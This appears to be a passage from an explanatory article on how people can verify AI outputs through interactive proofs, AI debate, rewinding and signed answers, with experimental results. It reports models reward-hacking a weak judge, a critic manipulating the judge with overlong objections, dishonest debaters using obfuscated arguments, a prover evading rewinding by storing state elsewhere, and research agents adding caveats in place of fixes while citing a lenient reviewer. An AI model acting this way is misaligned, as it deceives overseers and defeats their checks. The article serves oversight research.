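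An ordinary model of the same size gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time, but a user could not tell which answers were wrong. The self-proving models were slightly less accurate, but their proofs identify most of the correct answers. The saving in computation is not realistic for this task, because Euclid's method finds the divisor with far less work than running a language model. For harder tasks, somebody has to design a suitable interactive proof and find a way for the model to learn the prover's part.

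The method removes one risk of training on tests, which is that a model may learn to pass them without doing the task. If the verifier is sound and its software has no bugs, a model trained on the verifier's decisions can raise its score only by proving more correct answers.

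## AI work that depends on human judgement

A Lean proof or a succinct proof starts from an exact statement of what counts as correct, but much AI work has no such statement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Only a person can judge whether each passage is right, and having someone read the whole contract to give the model a single training score would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check such work with only a few human judgements.

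### Treating the judge as an oracle

Theorists model the person making the judgements as an oracle, and the task as an ordinary computation that sometimes queries the oracle with a yes-or-no question. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, a program could query the person about whether each clause is acceptable and then combine the answers. The verifier needs to know the program's output but can have the person answer only a few of the questions. The oracle can also be a database, the web or a laboratory test.

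Standard proof systems cannot check the answers when a computation asks a person questions. A circuit has no equation for a lawyer's opinion, so a prover that filled in the lawyer's answers could choose false ones and still satisfy every other equation. A protocol "relativizes" if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle, meaning any outside source of answers. The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, which rests on sum-check, does not relativize. It would still hold if the verifier could evaluate a polynomial that passes through all the oracle's answers, but a lawyer can only judge clauses, not random points between them.

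No design can fix this in general. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that efficient checking is impossible for some oracle computations. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 clauses are, and the prover hides one bad clause. A small random sample would probably miss it, and if the answers have no pattern linking the clauses, the verifier can't do much better than asking about every one. According to Guan and colleagues, the impossibility holds even if the dishonest prover has limited computing power.

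### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge. In the contract example, one system says that every clause is acceptable, the other replies that clause 4,312 is not, and the judge reads only that clause. In more complicated cases the debaters narrow their disagreement to one question, much as in a rollup's dispute game. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, whatever the oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little of a debate the judge has to read and concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgements.

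The 2018 result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more computing power. Their method works for a more limited class of problems.

Both versions assume that one debater is honest. Chen and colleagues add that the two must have equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other. Irving and his co-authors acknowledged that the approach depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Optimistic rollups also need one honest party, but an outsider can become the challenger. In the experiments described below, the two debaters are usually copies of the same model, so if one had a reason to hide a fault, we would expect the other to have the same reason.

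### Arguments that nobody can refute

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can beat an equally capable honest one. Suppose the dishonest debater supports a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but to win it must identify the faulty step, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't distinguish the flawed argument from a correct one of similar length.

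Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025. One debater breaks the claim into sub-claims, and the other only estimates how likely each one is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), honest debaters can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims do not change the conclusion.

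Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions rather than for each one, and the honest debater's winning strategy may depend on what its opponent does. Their protocol removes both weaknesses. In it, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and her opponent, Bob, either disputes one or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

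Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 do not. If Bob then checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim. If Alice says instead that 50 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on such a narrow margin.

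The savings grow when the papers' claims rest on further claims. Three levels, with 99 sub-claims under each claim, give 970,299 questions at the bottom. If Alice always claims a two-thirds majority, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/64, so about 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, expose it with 99 percent probability. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge purely as an oracle. Progress on more sensitive arguments would therefore require knowing something about how human judgements relate to each other.

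### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that these theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Experiments are needed to show whether debate leads real judges to the truth.

Early results on debate were mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts. From 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

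Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose the correct statement 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent after. Consultancy did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their statistical test does not support that (p = 1.0).

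A coin toss would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent is a real improvement but a weak check. The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the false statement in half the cases. In "open" consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), no known published test had shown any protocol beating open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

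The results for AI judges varied by model. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did compare debate with open consultancy, using AI judges and tasks that a program could score. One model proposed an answer and a copy of it acted as critic. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers:

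| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs of models.

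### Training with a debate

Debate is also meant to supply rewards during training, when a model has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also played the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

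Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability of training with a critic matters more than the two-point gain, because in work without known answers a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, a critic would probably usually manipulate the judge.

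Human judges also have weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a small experiment in which people judged more accurately when they relied on physical or concrete evidence. Debate experiments like this one cannot establish soundness, because they test only the strategies that today's debaters used.

### One prover and a tolerant computation

Chen and colleagues removed the second debater by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a program asks a million questions and reports the majority answer, and 60 percent of the true answers are yes. A dishonest prover would have to falsify at least 100,000 answers, a tenth of the total, to change the result.

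In outline, the prover supplies all the questions and answers and proves that the program would produce the claimed output from them. Ordinary proof methods can handle that part because it involves no oracle. The verifier then asks the oracle a few of the questions, chosen at random. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, so about 1/ε questions are likely to expose one. When ε is a tenth, the earlier sampling formula gives a 95 percent chance of exposing a false answer with 29 questions.

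The difficulty is in the part without an oracle. In the versions with statistical soundness, the verifier's running time still grows with the number of questions in the computation. A faster version has the prover commit to its answers with a hash function, which weakens the guarantee to computational soundness.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes. If one mistaken answer could reverse a conclusion, the conclusion would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

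This works against scattered mistakes but not against a prover that concentrates its lies. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses, and the contract passes only if a majority approves every clause. To hide one bad clause, the prover needs to falsify only three of the 50,000 answers. The method therefore suits the contract poorly unless its owner can accept a looser standard, such as no more than 1 percent of clauses being bad. Even then, a few false answers could change the result for a contract close to the limit.

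### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues got both a fast verifier and statistical soundness by resetting the AI model between questions, which can't be done with a human witness. A verifier that controls the model's computer can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another. The model then has no memory of the first question.

The earlier program, which doubles a number and adds one to give 2, 5, 11, 23 and 47, shows why this helps. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97 and a prover claims that the last number is 48. The verifier tests this by asking for two neighbouring numbers. If it asks for the third and fourth, the prover can answer 11 and 23. If it asks for the fourth and fifth, the prover can answer 72 and 48, because twice 72 plus one is 145, which is 48 modulo 97. Either answer passes because the prover can change its fourth number to suit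 the question.

With rewinding, the verifier asks for each number separately, restarting the prover from the same saved state each time. When the prover has to give the fourth number, it cannot tell whether the verifier is comparing it with the third or the fifth, so it has to give the same number in both cases. Its answers therefore form one fixed list. A list that starts with 2 and follows the rule must end in 47, so at least one pair in the false list breaks the rule. Rewinding replaces the commitment and removes the need for its hardness assumptions.

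The full protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier reads the circuit once and stores a summary that it can reuse for many inputs.
2. The prover runs the computation and encodes its record as in a succinct proof, this time including every answer from the oracle. It keeps the encoded record instead of sending it.
3. The verifier tests whether the record satisfies the circuit by asking for a few positions, and restores the prover's state before each request.
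4. The verifier picks some of the oracle's questions at random, recovers the recorded answers and puts the same questions to the oracle itself.
5. It accepts only if every test passes and every sampled answer matches.

A prover could defeat the protocol by recording earlier questions somewhere the verifier does not rewind and adapting its answers to them. An AI agent with a file system, internet access or a second copy running elsewhere might be able to do this. The method therefore suits a company checking a model on an isolated machine, not a customer using a model over the internet. Guan and colleagues also do not count the work of saving and restoring the model, although each restore means copying the state of what may be a very large model.

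### The test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that took only six pixels of an image and predicted whether they came from a given digit, such as a 5. It identified the right digit in 59.4 percent of these partial views. The computation ran the oracle on many random views of one image and reported whether most of the answers were yes.

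The researchers used 50 images and set the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, which means that a prover would have had to falsify almost a third of the answers. The table gives median results for five of the ten sizes tested, with running times as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the computation directly:

| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
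|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (2⁸) | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| about 1 million (2²⁰) | 76 | 3.97 times | 64.8 times |
| about 4.2 million (2²²) | 76 | 1.17 times | 60.9 times |
| about 16.8 million (2²⁴) | 78 | 0.39 times | 59.2 times |
| about 67.1 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 times | 58.8 times |

The median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 across all ten sizes, because it depends on the robustness and not on the size of the computation. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation once direct evaluation needed about seven million questions. These timings understate the time that could be saved, because the researchers had calculated the oracle's answers in advance and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If a person needed a minute for each question, 80 questions would take 80 minutes and 67 million would take about 128 years.

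The test was deliberately simple, and no person acted as the oracle. It computed a plain majority, which the verifier could have estimated without a prover by asking roughly 80 random questions. The protocol is needed when a program processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the researchers did not test such a program. They also chose images whose results were robust, so the experiment does not show how often results are robust in real tasks.

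An honest prover also needs all 67 million answers. It can look them up when the oracle is a classifier, but with a human judge it would presumably have to predict most of them. The published protocol rejects after a single mismatch, so an honest prover that predicted the judge correctly 99 percent of the time would pass all 80 checks in only 45 percent of cases. A robust computation should leave room for a protocol that tolerates a few mismatches.

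### A comparison with Flock

Rewinding can also speed up proofs of ordinary computations. Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a recent proof system that can prove many evaluations of a hash function at once. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 in the largest test.

Some of this gain comes from rewinding, because the prover doesn't have to hash its record to commit to it and can leave parts of the encoding unfinished until the verifier requests them. The rest comes from a lower security level, about 40 bits instead of Flock's usual 128. This is fair because a cheating prover gets only one attempt and can't retry in private, as it could with hash-based challenges. Unlike Flock's proofs, which can convince any number of strangers, a proof by rewinding convinces only the party that controls the machine.

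### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. The oracle digitally signs each question and answer. For example, a physician might sign each medical judgement and a laboratory each test result. The prover can then give a succinct proof that it holds valid signatures for all the answers and that the computation produces the claimed output from those answers.

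The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep its key secret. In return, the verifier can check that the conclusion is correct without learning anything else about confidential data, such as an employee's medical records. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no protocol can offer this privacy for every oracle computation without an addition like these signatures, and the same is true of debate.

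Signatures reduce the verifier's work but not the judge's. If a computation requires 10,000 medical opinions, a physician has to give and sign all 10,000, because the prover can't substitute predictions. The approach is therefore more useful when the judgements already exist, or a machine can easily produce them, than when human time is scarce.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

In all of these protocols, the verifier is a program that makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues instead study a person who questions a language model and may carry out a check incorrectly. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a set threshold, and rejects it if any check fails.

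An AI model might produce a conference schedule and claim that it contains no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random finds the problem with probability 1/100, whatever argument the model produces. More checks catch more false claims, but they also make it more likely that a reviewer's mistake will cause a true claim to be rejected. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time, a correct schedule passes all 50 of 50 checks only about 36 percent of the time.

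Zhang and colleagues proved limits on both kinds of error, but anyone using the method has to know how often a check passes a false claim and how often the reviewer makes a mistake. They did not measure these rates in people, and their simulations used a second language model as the reviewer.

### Two AI-produced studies that experts rejected

Some AI work, such as writing research papers, is far from anything these protocols can handle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The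 original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and drawn conclusions that did not follow. In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

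AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems. A copy of the model that could see only the finished paper did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. But it listed the most damaging faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected every paper.

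The study covers only two papers, so it is weak evidence of how often AI research fails. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result, but stronger models have appeared since.

The review needed experts on the exact question, and Kirgis and colleagues report that grading at this depth takes days. Spot checks or a debate could replace most of that effort only if somebody first wrote a program that turns small judgements into a verdict on a whole paper. That verdict would often not be robust, because one unjustified conclusion can invalidate a paper in which every other step is sound. Peer review also differs from the theorists' oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, in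 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.
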